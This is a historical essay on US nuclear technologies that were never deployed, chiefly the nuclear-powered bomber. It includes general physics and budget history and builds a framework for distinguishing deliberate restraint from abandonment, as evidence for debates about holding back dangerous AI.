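# Why some nuclear technologies were never deployed, and what that implies for dangerous AI

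## The nuclear projects and how they ended

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, the United States government developed, or at least funded studies of, several nuclear technologies that it never put into regular use. These included a bomber and a missile powered by reactors, a spacecraft propelled by exploding nuclear bombs, nuclear explosives for digging harbours, a bomb two hundred times as powerful as any ever detonated, and weapons meant to spread radioactive dust. The neutron bomb did go into production, but it never reached Europe, where its makers intended it to be used. Non-deployment means that somebody proposes or develops a technology but, for whatever reason, nobody puts it into regular use.

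These cases bear on the current dispute over whether governments and companies can hold back AI systems they judge too dangerous. People who think this is possible may cite frightening technologies that were never deployed. Whether those examples support their view depends on why each technology was never deployed, and working that out takes a little physics and some knowledge of how the US government made nuclear decisions.

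### Reactors, bombs and fallout

Atomic nuclei release energy in two ways. In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and splits it. This releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In fusion, light nuclei join, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. These nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at very high temperatures.

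A reactor and a fission bomb both depend on a chain reaction, but they differ in how fast the reaction grows. In a reactor, control rods absorb enough neutrons that each fission leads on average to one more, so the fuel gives off steady heat. That heat can boil water in a power station or, in principle, replace the heat from burning fuel in a jet engine. A bomb brings its fuel together suddenly, so that each fission sets off more than one other, and the reaction multiplies through dozens of generations in about a millionth of a second.

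Hydrogen bombs use both fission and fusion. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes the design that physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out at Los Alamos in 1951. Radiation from a fission bomb, the "primary", compresses a separate capsule of fuel, the "secondary", until fusion starts. In most such weapons, neutrons from the fusion then split uranium-238, and this fission supplies at least half of the energy.

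A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, a megaton a million and a gigaton a billion. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954, yielded 15 megatons. The Soviet Tsar Bomba, tested in October 1961, yielded 50 megatons and is the most powerful bomb ever detonated. Damage grows more slowly than yield. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure rises with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful wrecks an area roughly a hundred times as large. Wellerstein notes that many such scaling rules fail at gigaton yields, because the explosion in effect blows a hole in the atmosphere.

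The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive. When a bomb explodes near the ground, they mix with vaporised soil, rise with the cloud and come down as fallout over the following hours and days, often far downwind. Castle Bravo produced more fallout than the scientists had expected, and the authorities had to evacuate inhabited atolls. The amount a bomb produces depends largely on how much of its yield comes from fission. For the Tsar Bomba test, the Soviet designers replaced the uranium in the final stage with lead, which halved the yield from the full design's 100 megatons and cut the share from fission to about 3 percent. The explosion still released nearly two megatons' worth of fission products. Reactors make the same fragments, and one that draws air straight through its core can release some of them in its exhaust.

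Weapons designers have tried both to exploit radioactivity and to limit it. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, defines a radiological weapon as one that disperses radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as a burst of lethal radiation, which can pass through a tank's armour. It leaves little or no fallout, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017).

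Setting off nuclear explosives underground to free trapped natural gas contaminated the gas with tritium, one of the two hydrogen isotopes used as fusion fuel. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about twelve years, but it behaves chemically like ordinary hydrogen. Natural gas is mostly methane, a compound of carbon and hydrogen, so tritium can replace some of the ordinary hydrogen in the gas itself. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) lists tritium, krypton-85 and xenon-133 as products that no filter could remove. Before the first such experiment, a laboratory spokesman told a public meeting that the gas would not be fit for unrestricted use unless the operators diluted it with clean gas.

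### Who decided in Washington

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under civilian management, though mainly for military ends. It created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government what a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history calls a virtual monopoly. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the field to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear energy and protecting the public from its hazards. Another NRC history calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". According to the NRC's *Our History*, the safety rules had to protect people without burdening the young industry so heavily that it stopped growing.

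The AEC wanted to dig a harbour with nuclear explosives and was also the agency responsible for radiation safety. Critics called this a conflict of interest for years, and in 1974 Congress replaced the commission. Its regulators became the NRC, while weapons development went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and later to the Department of Energy.

The AEC could build a reactor or a warhead, but for a weapon it also needed the Defense Department as a customer. On the nuclear aircraft, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, the AEC was responsible for the reactor and its shielding, and the Air Force for the rest of the plane. The AEC spent $508 million, the Air Force $518 million, and the Navy $14 million.

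The Defense Department influenced weapons projects mainly through the military requirement, a formal statement by the department or the armed forces that they need a particular weapon. Without one, American funding for a weapon usually stops. In Physics Today's *Project Orion*, a reviewer who had served on a government committee on the response to Sputnik recalls that the Air Force normally had to confine itself to projects that met military requirements, but still managed to include the bomb-propelled spacecraft.

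Congress funded nuclear projects, and each project had to get past more than one committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, oversaw the AEC and was often keener on its projects than the executive branch. In early 1955 the committee met aboard the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, 300 feet under the Atlantic, and told the Air Force and the AEC to move faster on the nuclear aircraft, as Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* recounts. The appropriations committees then decided how much money an agency got. In one case described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), the AEC asked for $8 million for a year's work on the Pluto missile's reactor. The Joint Committee recommended $1.5 million less, and the House Appropriations Committee cut another $5.5 million, which left $1 million. Presidents also intervened, as John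 F. Kennedy did over the aircraft in 1961 and Jimmy Carter did over the neutron bomb in 1978.

### Atoms for Peace and the fear of Soviet leads

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave the United Nations General Assembly a speech soon known as "Atoms for Peace". "My country wants to be constructive, not destructive," he told the delegates, and the Act of 1954 wrote that aim into law. The speech suited the country's mood. American scientists and engineers expected the atom to supply very cheap electricity, desalinate seawater and power ships and aircraft, and the submarine *Nautilus*, launched in 1954, seemed to confirm their hopes. Stephen Schwartz, who studies the history of nuclear weapons spending, told Smithsonian magazine that many people who worked on the bomb also strongly wanted to find something beneficial in nuclear energy.

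Project Plowshare, the AEC's programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, grew out of that wish. These were detonations for civilian purposes, such as digging a harbour or releasing natural gas. The Nevada National Security Site, the former test range where many of the experiments took place, credits Eisenhower's speech with introducing the concept. That seems to give the speech too much credit. Pell traces the idea of digging with bombs to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, began to wonder whether nuclear explosives could cut a new sea-level canal. Brown was the Pentagon's head of research when Pluto ran short of money in 1964, and Carter's defence secretary during the quarrel over the neutron bomb. The same few people often judged one project after promoting another.

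Fear of the Soviet Union also made funding easier to get. The Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and on 4 October 1957 they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The following year the trade magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that they were already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. Soviet engineers never got further than carrying a reactor in an aeroplane that flew on its ordinary engines, which the Americans had done in 1955. The details in the article matched classified intelligence reports, and some historians suspect that somebody leaked them to win support for the American programme.

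Rivalry explains less in other cases. The Allies took precautions against German radiological weapons before the Normandy landings, but Potter and colleagues find that perceived foreign threats were largely irrelevant to how the American radiological programme developed.

### Seven projects

The projects differed greatly in scale and in how far they got. The nuclear aircraft cost about a hundred times as much as Orion, the bomb-propelled spacecraft, which received $10.5 million in government spending according to New Atlas. Orion was mostly a study. *Priorities in Space Science Enabled by Nuclear Power and Propulsion* (National Research Council, 2006) describes its hardware as small models and conventional explosives. Pluto had a working reactor, which ran for five minutes at 513 megawatts in 1964, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023).

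Radiological weapons have the longest history. An American government report of May 1941 mentions them, according to Kaplan in *Death Dust*, an interview with three of the researchers behind the book of the same name. A GAO review documents field tests in Tennessee and Utah between 1948 and 1952.

| Project | Dates | Money spent | Furthest stage reached | How it ended | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
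| Nuclear aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1,040 million | Jet engines ran on reactor heat on the ground; a bomber carried a working reactor that did not drive it | President Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961 | GAO; Smithsonian magazine |
| Pluto missile | 1957–1964 | $260 million | Full-power run of the reactor on the ground | The AEC and the Air Force cancelled it on 1 July 1964 | Nevada National Security Site |
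| Orion spacecraft | 1955–1965 | $10.5 million | Model tests with conventional explosives | Funding stopped in 1965 | National Research Council; New Atlas |
| Plowshare explosions | 1957 to 1975 or 1977 | $82 million on natural gas alone | 27 tests with 35 nuclear explosives, 1961–1973 | The government discontinued the programme | Pell; Nevada National Security Site |
| Gigaton bomb (Gnomon and Sundial) | 1954 and several years after | Not known | Design work and a plan to test a prototype in 1956 | The test never took place | Wellerstein |
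| Radiological weapons | 1941 to the 1950s | Not known | Field tests towards a munition for dropping from the air | The programme faded out in the 1950s | Kaplan; GAO |
| Neutron bomb | 1958–2003 | Not known | Production from 1981 | The weapons stayed in storage in the United States; the last shell went for destruction in 2003 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. All the sums are in the dollars of the time, and the billion spent on the aircraft would be about $12 billion today. In the month Pluto was cancelled, Air & Space Forces Magazine put the spending on it at only a little over $200 million. The Nevada site gives the end of the 1975 fiscal year as Plowshare's closing date, while Pell gives 1977 and puts the cost of the whole programme in the hundreds of millions.

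The neutron bomb is the weakest example of non-deployment among these projects, because the US Army fielded a neutron warhead for a few months on Sprint, a missile for shooting down other missiles, before retiring it in 1975. The United States never deployed neutron weapons in Europe. President Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has examined in partly declassified form, authorised production but restricted the stockpile to the United States.

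All seven projects frightened somebody, and none was deployed for long, but the fear may not be why they ended. Governments drop some dangerous machines because of the danger and others because they don't work or nobody needs them, and from a distance these decisions look the same. Which of the seven did the United States hold back because they were dangerous, and which would it have dropped anyway?

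## What counts as deliberate restraint

Separating the technologies that people held back from those they would have dropped anyway takes narrower terms than non-deployment.

Delay means that a technology goes into regular use later than it could have. Abandonment means that it is not deployed, and would not have been even if nobody had worried about harm to others, because it failed, cost too much or filled no need. Restraint means that it is not deployed but would have been without that worry.

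A decision can count as restraint even if the person making it doesn't share the worry behind it. If a minister thinks a machine is safe but cancels it because voters fear for their children, that is still restraint. But it matters who would be harmed. An air force that gives up an engine because it would irradiate the crew is protecting its own people, and a government that holds back a weapon for fear of retaliation is protecting itself. Neither decision is evidence that harm to outsiders can stop a technology.

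This usage is close to what AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, calls a "resisted technological temptation". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses the phrase for cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. These downsides include risks the decision-maker does not believe in, as with the minister above.

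Other writers use broader definitions. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studies why organisations drop AI projects, and calls any decision to stop building or using a system "abandonment", even when the motive is ethical. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" almost as broadly. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he defines it as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment, without reference to motive. Restraint is bound to look more common under this definition than under a narrower one that specifies a motive.

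### Maas's survey of untaken paths

Maas's essay surveys technologies that arrived late or never arrived. The table groups most of them by the reason Maas gives.

| Outcome | Reason given | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nobody saw an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, introduced to weaving in 1733 after five thousand years |
| Delay | Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed |
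| Delay | Cultural taste | Electric cars, which lost out to petrol cars that buyers saw as more masculine and better for touring |
| Delay | Government policy | Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns |
| Delay | Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons; early Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| Delay | Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, while money and hardware favoured other kinds of AI |
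| Dropped | Concern about risks, and treaty commitments | Nuclear-powered cruise missiles; space-based missile defences such as Excalibur |
| Dropped | Treaties | Weather control of the Vietnam War era |
| Dropped | Concern about risks, and cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Dropped | Conflicts of interest within the elite | French hovertrains |
| Dropped | A shift of funds to more applied work | A ten-year Pentagon programme to develop "machines that think" |
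| Dropped | None | Teller's 10-gigaton bomb; radiological weapons; most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered; a Soviet forerunner of the internet |

Fear of harming others is one of many motives here. Maas sees genuine concern over risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases", and some of these motives, such as international standing, have little to do with harm to outsiders. Maas has also compiled a longlist of about 160 candidates, but acknowledges that many need much more investigation.

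Several of the one-line explanations are open to dispute. Early electric cars had weak batteries and a short range, so buyers who wanted to go touring had a practical reason to choose petrol. Maas describes a 250-year firearms ban in Japan, but Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT) describes tight restrictions on making and owning weapons, under which gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate. Japan's civil wars had also ended, so the government had much less use for better guns.

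Maas and AI Impacts seem to disagree about why Excalibur was never deployed. Maas cites concern about risks and treaties. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* leaves it off the list of resisted temptations and groups it with cases where people failed to pursue a technology for other reasons, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War. AI Impacts has not investigated the case, and Maas gives it half a line. The AI Impacts page also lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible resisted temptation, but AI Impacts has not investigated that case either. Such lists are useful for finding possible cases of restraint, but not for estimating how often it happens.

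### Five questions

The following questions are a working tool for sorting cases, not an established measure. Two careful people could answer them differently for the same project.

1. Was the technology feasible with the knowledge and resources of the time?
2. Did someone with power and money want it?
3. Was a substitute at hand?
4. Did concern about harm to others change the decision?
5. Did the decision last?

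Dropping a technology counts as deliberate restraint only if it was feasible, meaning it could have done its job in service, because otherwise nobody gave anything up. A successful test is not enough to show feasibility, since a prototype can run well on a test stand and still be useless in service.

It is often harder to establish who wanted a technology. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa ran into this problem when summing up three cases: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But those benefits would be spread over the whole world, and temptation is only the gain expected by an actor with the power to go ahead. Similarly, an earlier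 covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

If a government already has a substitute for a new technology, it is tempted only by what the new technology adds. A government with ballistic missiles loses little by giving up a nuclear-powered bomber, however much the bomber frightens people.

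The question about concern is the hardest of the five, since it asks about something that did not happen. It rests on what philosophers call a counterfactual theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the basic idea is that "event c caused event e" can be explained as "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". Government decisions are rarely so clear-cut, and chances suit them better:

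*difference = chance of deployment had the harm been absent − chance of deployment as things stood*

Both chances are estimated as of just before the decision, since afterwards everyone knows the outcome. "Had the harm been absent" means that the technology would have been harmless to outsiders and everyone would have known it. We assume that its performance, its competitors and its price, excluding the cost of safety measures, would have been the same.

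In an invented case, an agriculture ministry is considering a weedkiller that aircraft would spray over wheat. There is an 80 percent chance that it works and, if it works, a 75 percent chance that the ministry finds the money. With no other obstacle, its chance of going into use is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. But the spray drifts onto nearby villages, and fear of harming the villagers would stop two out of three projects that had got this far. That fear lowers the chance by 40 percentage points, to 20 percent.

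If the ministry then drops the weedkiller, concern for the villagers may not have been the reason. Out of 100 such projects, 80 would be dropped, and 40 of those would have been dropped even without that concern. If concern never saves a project that would otherwise be dropped, there is a 50% chance that it was the reason the ministry dropped this one.

Now suppose that the weedkiller has only a 20 percent chance of working and, because ploughing is cheap, only a 15 percent chance of being funded. Without the drift, its chance of going into use would be 3 percent. Concern about the drift is as strong as before and again stops two projects out of three, which leaves 1 percent, so the difference is now 2 points. Out of 100 such projects, 99 would come to nothing, but concern would have decided the matter in only two of those, even if every minister had spoken sincerely about the children in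 the villages and historians could quote them at length.

The decision to abandon this second weedkiller was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each sufficient, or very nearly sufficient, to produce it. Removing the concern would have made little difference, but that does not show the concern was weak, because the weedkiller would most likely also have failed without the shortage of money. Hitchcock (2007), a philosopher, notes that many authors regard overdetermination as a counterexample to the claim that an effect would not have happened without its cause. They may be right about causation in general, but a technology that would most likely have failed anyway is very little evidence of whether concern can stop one that would otherwise go ahead. Such a case therefore counts as abandonment, which leaves open whether the concern alone could have stopped the weedkiller.

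A decision to give up a technology has to last to count as restraint rather than delay. Chappidi and Singh excluded many AI systems from their sample of abandoned ones because the operators had only paused, altered or moved them. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh.

Italy's rejection of nuclear power gives unusually clear answers to most of these questions, although Italy had already deployed the technology and was giving up four working plants. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of nuclear power by Jeffrey Heninger, describes the history. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, so the technology is clearly feasible. After the Chernobyl disaster, between 70 and 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 all four plants had shut.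 A government elected in 2008 wanted to build new ones and estimated that going without nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. That government had an interest in a high estimate, but the figure does show that someone in power was tempted. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. Italy had other sources of electricity throughout, which made refusing easier, but concern about accidents plainly changed the decision.

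### Restraint that acts through cost

Officials often end a project "for economic reasons", but sometimes the project is expensive because people are worried about it. A regulator may require thicker walls, or protesters may delay construction in court while interest builds up. If the project would have gone ahead without those expenses, concern about harm stopped it, even if the people who cancelled it looked only at the accounts. Such a case looks like abandonment but is restraint acting through cost, which can happen without anyone intending it.

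American nuclear power is the best-studied example. Here too, the country deployed the technology widely, but new construction nearly stopped. AI Impacts recounts that anti-nuclear groups could block individual plants but never defeated nuclear power nationally. The NRC kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes when plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists sought this result or regulators had no incentive to see plants built. The answer doesn't affect the test, because the rules existed to protect the public either way.

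Estimates differ on how much of the extra cost came from safety rules. Korzekwa's summary for AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase to costly regulation, including safety oversight. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) finds a more mixed set of causes. It models the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. It attributes roughly 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with the work, and another 30 percent or so to research and development, mainly a new design. It attributes the remaining 40 percent or so to other slowdowns on site, which it links to falling morale and to workers waiting for materials and tools.

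These shares are rough. The new design's steel shell was five times as thick as the old one's, partly for a safety reason, so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help. Constantly changing rules probably also hurt morale. But the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Concern about accidents may therefore explain more than 30 percent of the increase, but probably not all of it.

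A project cancelled over its cost counts as restraint only if safety rules added enough to that cost to make the project no longer worth building. Even the exact share of the cost increase caused by the rules would not settle this on its own. Imagine a plant worth $150 million to its owners, who cancel it when the estimated cost rises from $100 million to $200 million. If safety rules caused 30 percent of the rise, the plant would have cost $170 million without them, and the owners would still have cancelled it. If the rules caused 60 percent, it would have cost $140 million without them, and the owners would have built it. Only the second case is restraint, though the owners could issue the same press release in both.

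Concern can also raise costs more slowly. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, so early opposition may keep a technology expensive for decades, and by then the high price seems to be due to engineering rather than opposition. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power. This is hard to show for American reactors, because building more of them doesn't seem to have made them cheaper. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined four standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But the rules kept changing, so nobody knows how costs would have changed under stable rules.

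### Forgotten projects and moral stories

Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that the known cases may understate how common restraint is. People remember new weapons and failed arms control, while proposals that nobody built end up in footnotes or leave no public record. When a state gives up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers may also wrongly assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could.

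The point about misreading is good, but the point about forgotten projects is weaker because it concerns the number of cases rather than the proportion of each kind. A great many forgotten projects must simply have failed, and these may well outnumber the rest.

Chappidi and Singh give some reason to think that obscure AI projects tend to end because of ordinary development problems. In a public database of AI incidents, they found 91 abandoned systems, and ethical concerns had contributed to the end of 81 of them. They also asked practitioners about 17 projects they had worked on, most of them unknown to the public. Ethical concerns came up in 3 of those cases and ordinary development problems in 14. The survey was small, and five of the 17 projects had gone ahead although the respondent thought they shouldn't have. The database, meanwhile, exists to collect controversies. But if the pattern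 holds, finding more obscure projects would reduce the share of known cases that involve restraint.

Official explanations can also hide a concern. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of running the model.

People who prefer a moral explanation make the opposite error. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) traces one such story. In August 1945 the Allies were holding ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, when news came of the bombing of Hiroshima. Within two days the ten had settled on a memorandum about their wartime work. The memorandum grew into the claim that German scientists had only ever wanted a peaceful reactor. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk went further in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a book that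 caused a sensation, and wrote that the scientists had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler.

Two of the physicists, Erich Bagge and Kurt Diebner, then published a doctored version of Bagge's diary to similar effect. In the original, Bagge had complained that some of Germany's best physicists didn't "lift a finger" to help isolate uranium-235, the material for a bomb. Jungk eventually called his own book an example of "the temptation of wishful thinking in history". Many other historians accept Mark Walker's less flattering explanation that German officials and scientists did not think a bomb could be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. On that account the German bomb is a case of abandonment, although for decades many readers believed that the physicists had held back out of conscience.

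Budget papers and committee records from the time of the decision deserve the most weight, because the people who wrote them did not know how events would turn out, and a vote to cut off money is part of the decision itself. Memoirs come next, since memoirists may know things that nobody wrote down at the time, but they also know which choices later readers will admire. Popular retellings come last, except where they can be traced to documents.

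Records from the time also have faults. Officials who want money exaggerate what a machine can do, and officials who cancel it may prefer to cite cost, because citing danger would raise the question of why they started. The Allies secretly recorded the conversations at Farm Hall but transcribed only the parts they thought important, and for all but a few passages only the English translation survives. In the 1990s, two authors used those transcripts to portray Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the ten scientists held there. One described him as a man who denied Hitler the bomb, and the other as the moral equal of the worst Nazis.

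Dates are often better evidence of why a project was cancelled than stated reasons are. If a project lost its funding a year before anyone outside the government had heard of it, public protest was not the cause, whatever the protesters or officials wrote afterwards.

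## Technical failure and the nuclear-powered aircraft

The nuclear-powered bomber seems to have gone undeployed because it would not have been much use, yet Maas's survey attributes its end to concern about risks, along with cost. Auditors went through the programme's papers soon after it closed, so there is good evidence of who decided what, and when. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) includes a dated history of more than fifty pages as an appendix. The auditors found that after 15 years and a billion dollars, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

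### How a reactor can drive a jet engine

A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, heats it by burning fuel, and lets it expand through a turbine and out of a nozzle at the back. The turbine drives the compressor, and the escaping air pushes the aircraft forward. The heat can also come from a reactor. A kilogram of uranium-235, if all of it splits, releases as much heat as nearly two million kilograms of jet fuel. A nuclear bomber could in principle fly from the middle of the United States to any target in the world and back by a roundabout route, without refuelling.

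Heating an engine's air with a reactor is difficult. The reactor's solid fuel must always be hotter than the air it heats, directly or through a coolant, without melting or cracking. In an ordinary engine, by contrast, the burning gas can be hotter than the metal around it. Thrust depends heavily on how hot the air gets. According to GAO, one planned version of a General Electric engine, with metal fuel elements and air entering the turbine at about 1,500°F (815°C), was to produce 26,000 pounds of thrust. A version with more advanced fuel and air at 1,700°F (925°C) was to produce 42,000 pounds.

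General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which air from the compressor passes straight through the reactor core to the turbine. This is the simpler arrangement, but it makes the exhaust radioactive because neutrons in the core act on argon and other components of the air. At the Idaho test site, fuel elements also sometimes ruptured or melted and released fission products, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024). Air also picks up heat poorly, so the core needs a large hot surface, which makes it bulky.

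Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the core to a heat exchanger. There it warms a second loop of liquid metal, which runs to radiators inside the jet engine. The air never touches the core, so the exhaust isn't radioactive unless something leaks. Liquid metal carries heat so well that the core can be smaller and its shield lighter, but the aircraft has to carry pumps, radiators and pipes full of very hot metal.

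In November 1959 the AEC compared the direct and indirect cycles and could not choose between them. The direct cycle was further along, but its reactor and shield were large and heavy. Nobody had used the indirect cycle's coolant in a reactor, its structural alloy was still under development, and its contractor, Pratt & Whitney, had never built or operated a reactor. By the end the government had spent about $563 million on the direct cycle and $280 million on the indirect one.

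### The weight of the shield

A running reactor gives off gamma rays, which dense metals such as lead absorb, and neutrons, which water, rubber and other materials rich in hydrogen slow down. For the more penetrating gamma rays, about 5 centimetres of lead stops nine-tenths of the radiation. The next 5 centimetres stops nine-tenths of what is left, and so on, so the radiation falls exponentially with thickness:

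*share getting through = 10^(−thickness in centimetres ÷ 5)*

Twenty centimetres of lead therefore lets through about one part in 10,000. But if the shield has to protect people in every direction, the lead must cover the whole surface of the reactor. For a sphere,

*weight = density × 4/3 × π × [(radius + thickness)³ − radius³]*

Lead weighs 11.3 tonnes per cubic metre. A lead shell 20 centimetres thick around a sphere with a radius of 1 metre has a volume of about 3.05 cubic metres and weighs about 35 tonnes. Each 5-centimetre layer weighs more than the one beneath it because it surrounds a larger sphere. The first layer weighs about 7.5 tonnes, and a fifth, to bring the radiation down to one part in 100,000, would weigh nearly 11 tonnes.

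The size of the reactor matters even more. Around a sphere with half the radius, the same 20 centimetres of lead weighs only about 10 tonnes, so the direct cycle's bulky core was a serious handicap. This estimate leaves out the neutron shield and the large air openings a direct-cycle reactor needs, through which radiation can escape.

Engineers could save weight by dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew, who sat in a small compartment as far from the reactor as possible and needed thick protection mainly on the side facing it. The Air Force tried this on a converted B-36 bomber, which made 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957 with a reactor in its bomb bay. The reactor did not power the aircraft. It ran for 89 of the 215 flight hours so that engineers could test the shielding and measure the effects of radiation on the aircraft.

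Aviation Week's *1958*, a retrospective of the magazine's coverage, gives the weights as 35,000 pounds for the reactor, 12 tons for the crew's lead and rubber compartment, and 4 tons for a lead disc between the two. The total is about 30 tonnes, not counting the water barriers. Much of that weight was for a reactor that produced only one megawatt according to Smithsonian magazine, or three according to the CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea*. A later reactor that ran two jet engines on the ground produced up to 35 megawatts, according to Waid's *History in Two*, an Air Force history. Shielding against 35 times the radiation would need nearly 8 centimetres more lead, which would increase the weight of the 35-tonne shell in the example above to about 51 tonnes. The designers of the Idaho hangar expected the finished bomber to weigh at least 600,000 pounds, nearly 50% more than a fully loaded B-36.

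Around the start of 1956, General Electric's first test reactor became the first to run a jet engine on nuclear heat alone, but it gave off more gamma radiation than expected, which meant a heavier shield. A divided shield protects only the crew, so tyres, oils and electronics elsewhere in the aircraft have to withstand the radiation, as do the people who service it. In Idaho, a shielded locomotive hauled the engines to and from the test stand. On the third test reactor, operators pumped mercury into the space around the core after each run so that technicians could climb back onto the machine. Some supporters of the programme proposed using older airmen, who would probably die of something else before the radiation killed them, so that the shield could be lighter.

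### Eight aims in nine years

The Air Force began paying for studies of nuclear-powered aircraft in May 1946. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a group of experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged that some kind of nuclear flight was probably achievable. They expected it to take at least fifteen years and a billion dollars, by which time guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete. The forecast was good, but fifteen years and a billion dollars did not produce a nuclear-powered flight. In *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, Gasser (2023), who was an Air Force engineering officer on the project at the time, remembers the estimate as twenty years and recalls that it depressed many of the staff for a while, then made most of them more determined.

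In December 1948 the AEC asked the Defense Department whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was worth having. More than two years later, in March 1951, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that there was a military requirement for a nuclear aircraft engine. GAO counts eight different aims for the program between April 1952 and March 1961, one of which lasted only about two months. The table lists the main decisions against the aircraft and the reasons given in GAO's history.

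| Date | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 1953 | The government cut the programme back and cancelled a nuclear-powered B-36 | The National Security Council did not consider it necessary for national security; Air Force advisers thought the technology was not ready |
| December 1956 | The government cancelled a bomber that was to cruise on nuclear power and reach supersonic speed near the target | Limits of reactor materials made it too heavy and its supersonic range too short; tight budgets |
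| February 1958 | President Eisenhower refused to speed up a first flight | It would take effort away from an aircraft of military use |
| October–November 1958 | The Defense Department refused money for flight tests | Budget limits |
| December 1958 | The AEC refused to allow a flight-test base in Idaho | Radioactive contamination from a crash |
| July 1959 | The Defense Department dropped a slower, missile-carrying bomber and put off all flight plans | No useful aircraft before about 1970; early flights would hold up work on a better reactor |
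| March 1961 | President Kennedy ended the programme | A useful aircraft was still remote, and a first flight would cost at least another $1 billion |

Danger to the public was the main reason for only one of these seven decisions. The others were based mostly on performance and money. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary behind the 1953 cut, thought the aircraft would have been "a bum airplane" even if everything had worked perfectly. Three reviews in 1957 each found either that the supersonic bomber was beyond existing technology or that nobody could promise it by any particular date.

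Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, gave the harshest verdict. He wrote in July 1959 that the programme had wasted most of its money on short cuts to an early flight, and was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". Smithsonian magazine credits this passage to GAO, but GAO was quoting York. The passage is better evidence coming from York, because he was explaining his own decision as he made it.

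The programme's supporters in Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy instead blamed indecision at the top, rivalry between the services and the lack of any target date. GAO partly agreed, since it did not believe that such a complex project could succeed efficiently while its aims kept changing. The engineers had also made real progress. The AEC's advisers concluded in 1959 that the direct cycle was good enough to fly an experimental aircraft. In January 1961 the head of General Electric's nuclear aircraft department told engineers that the engine could be ready whenever an airframe was.

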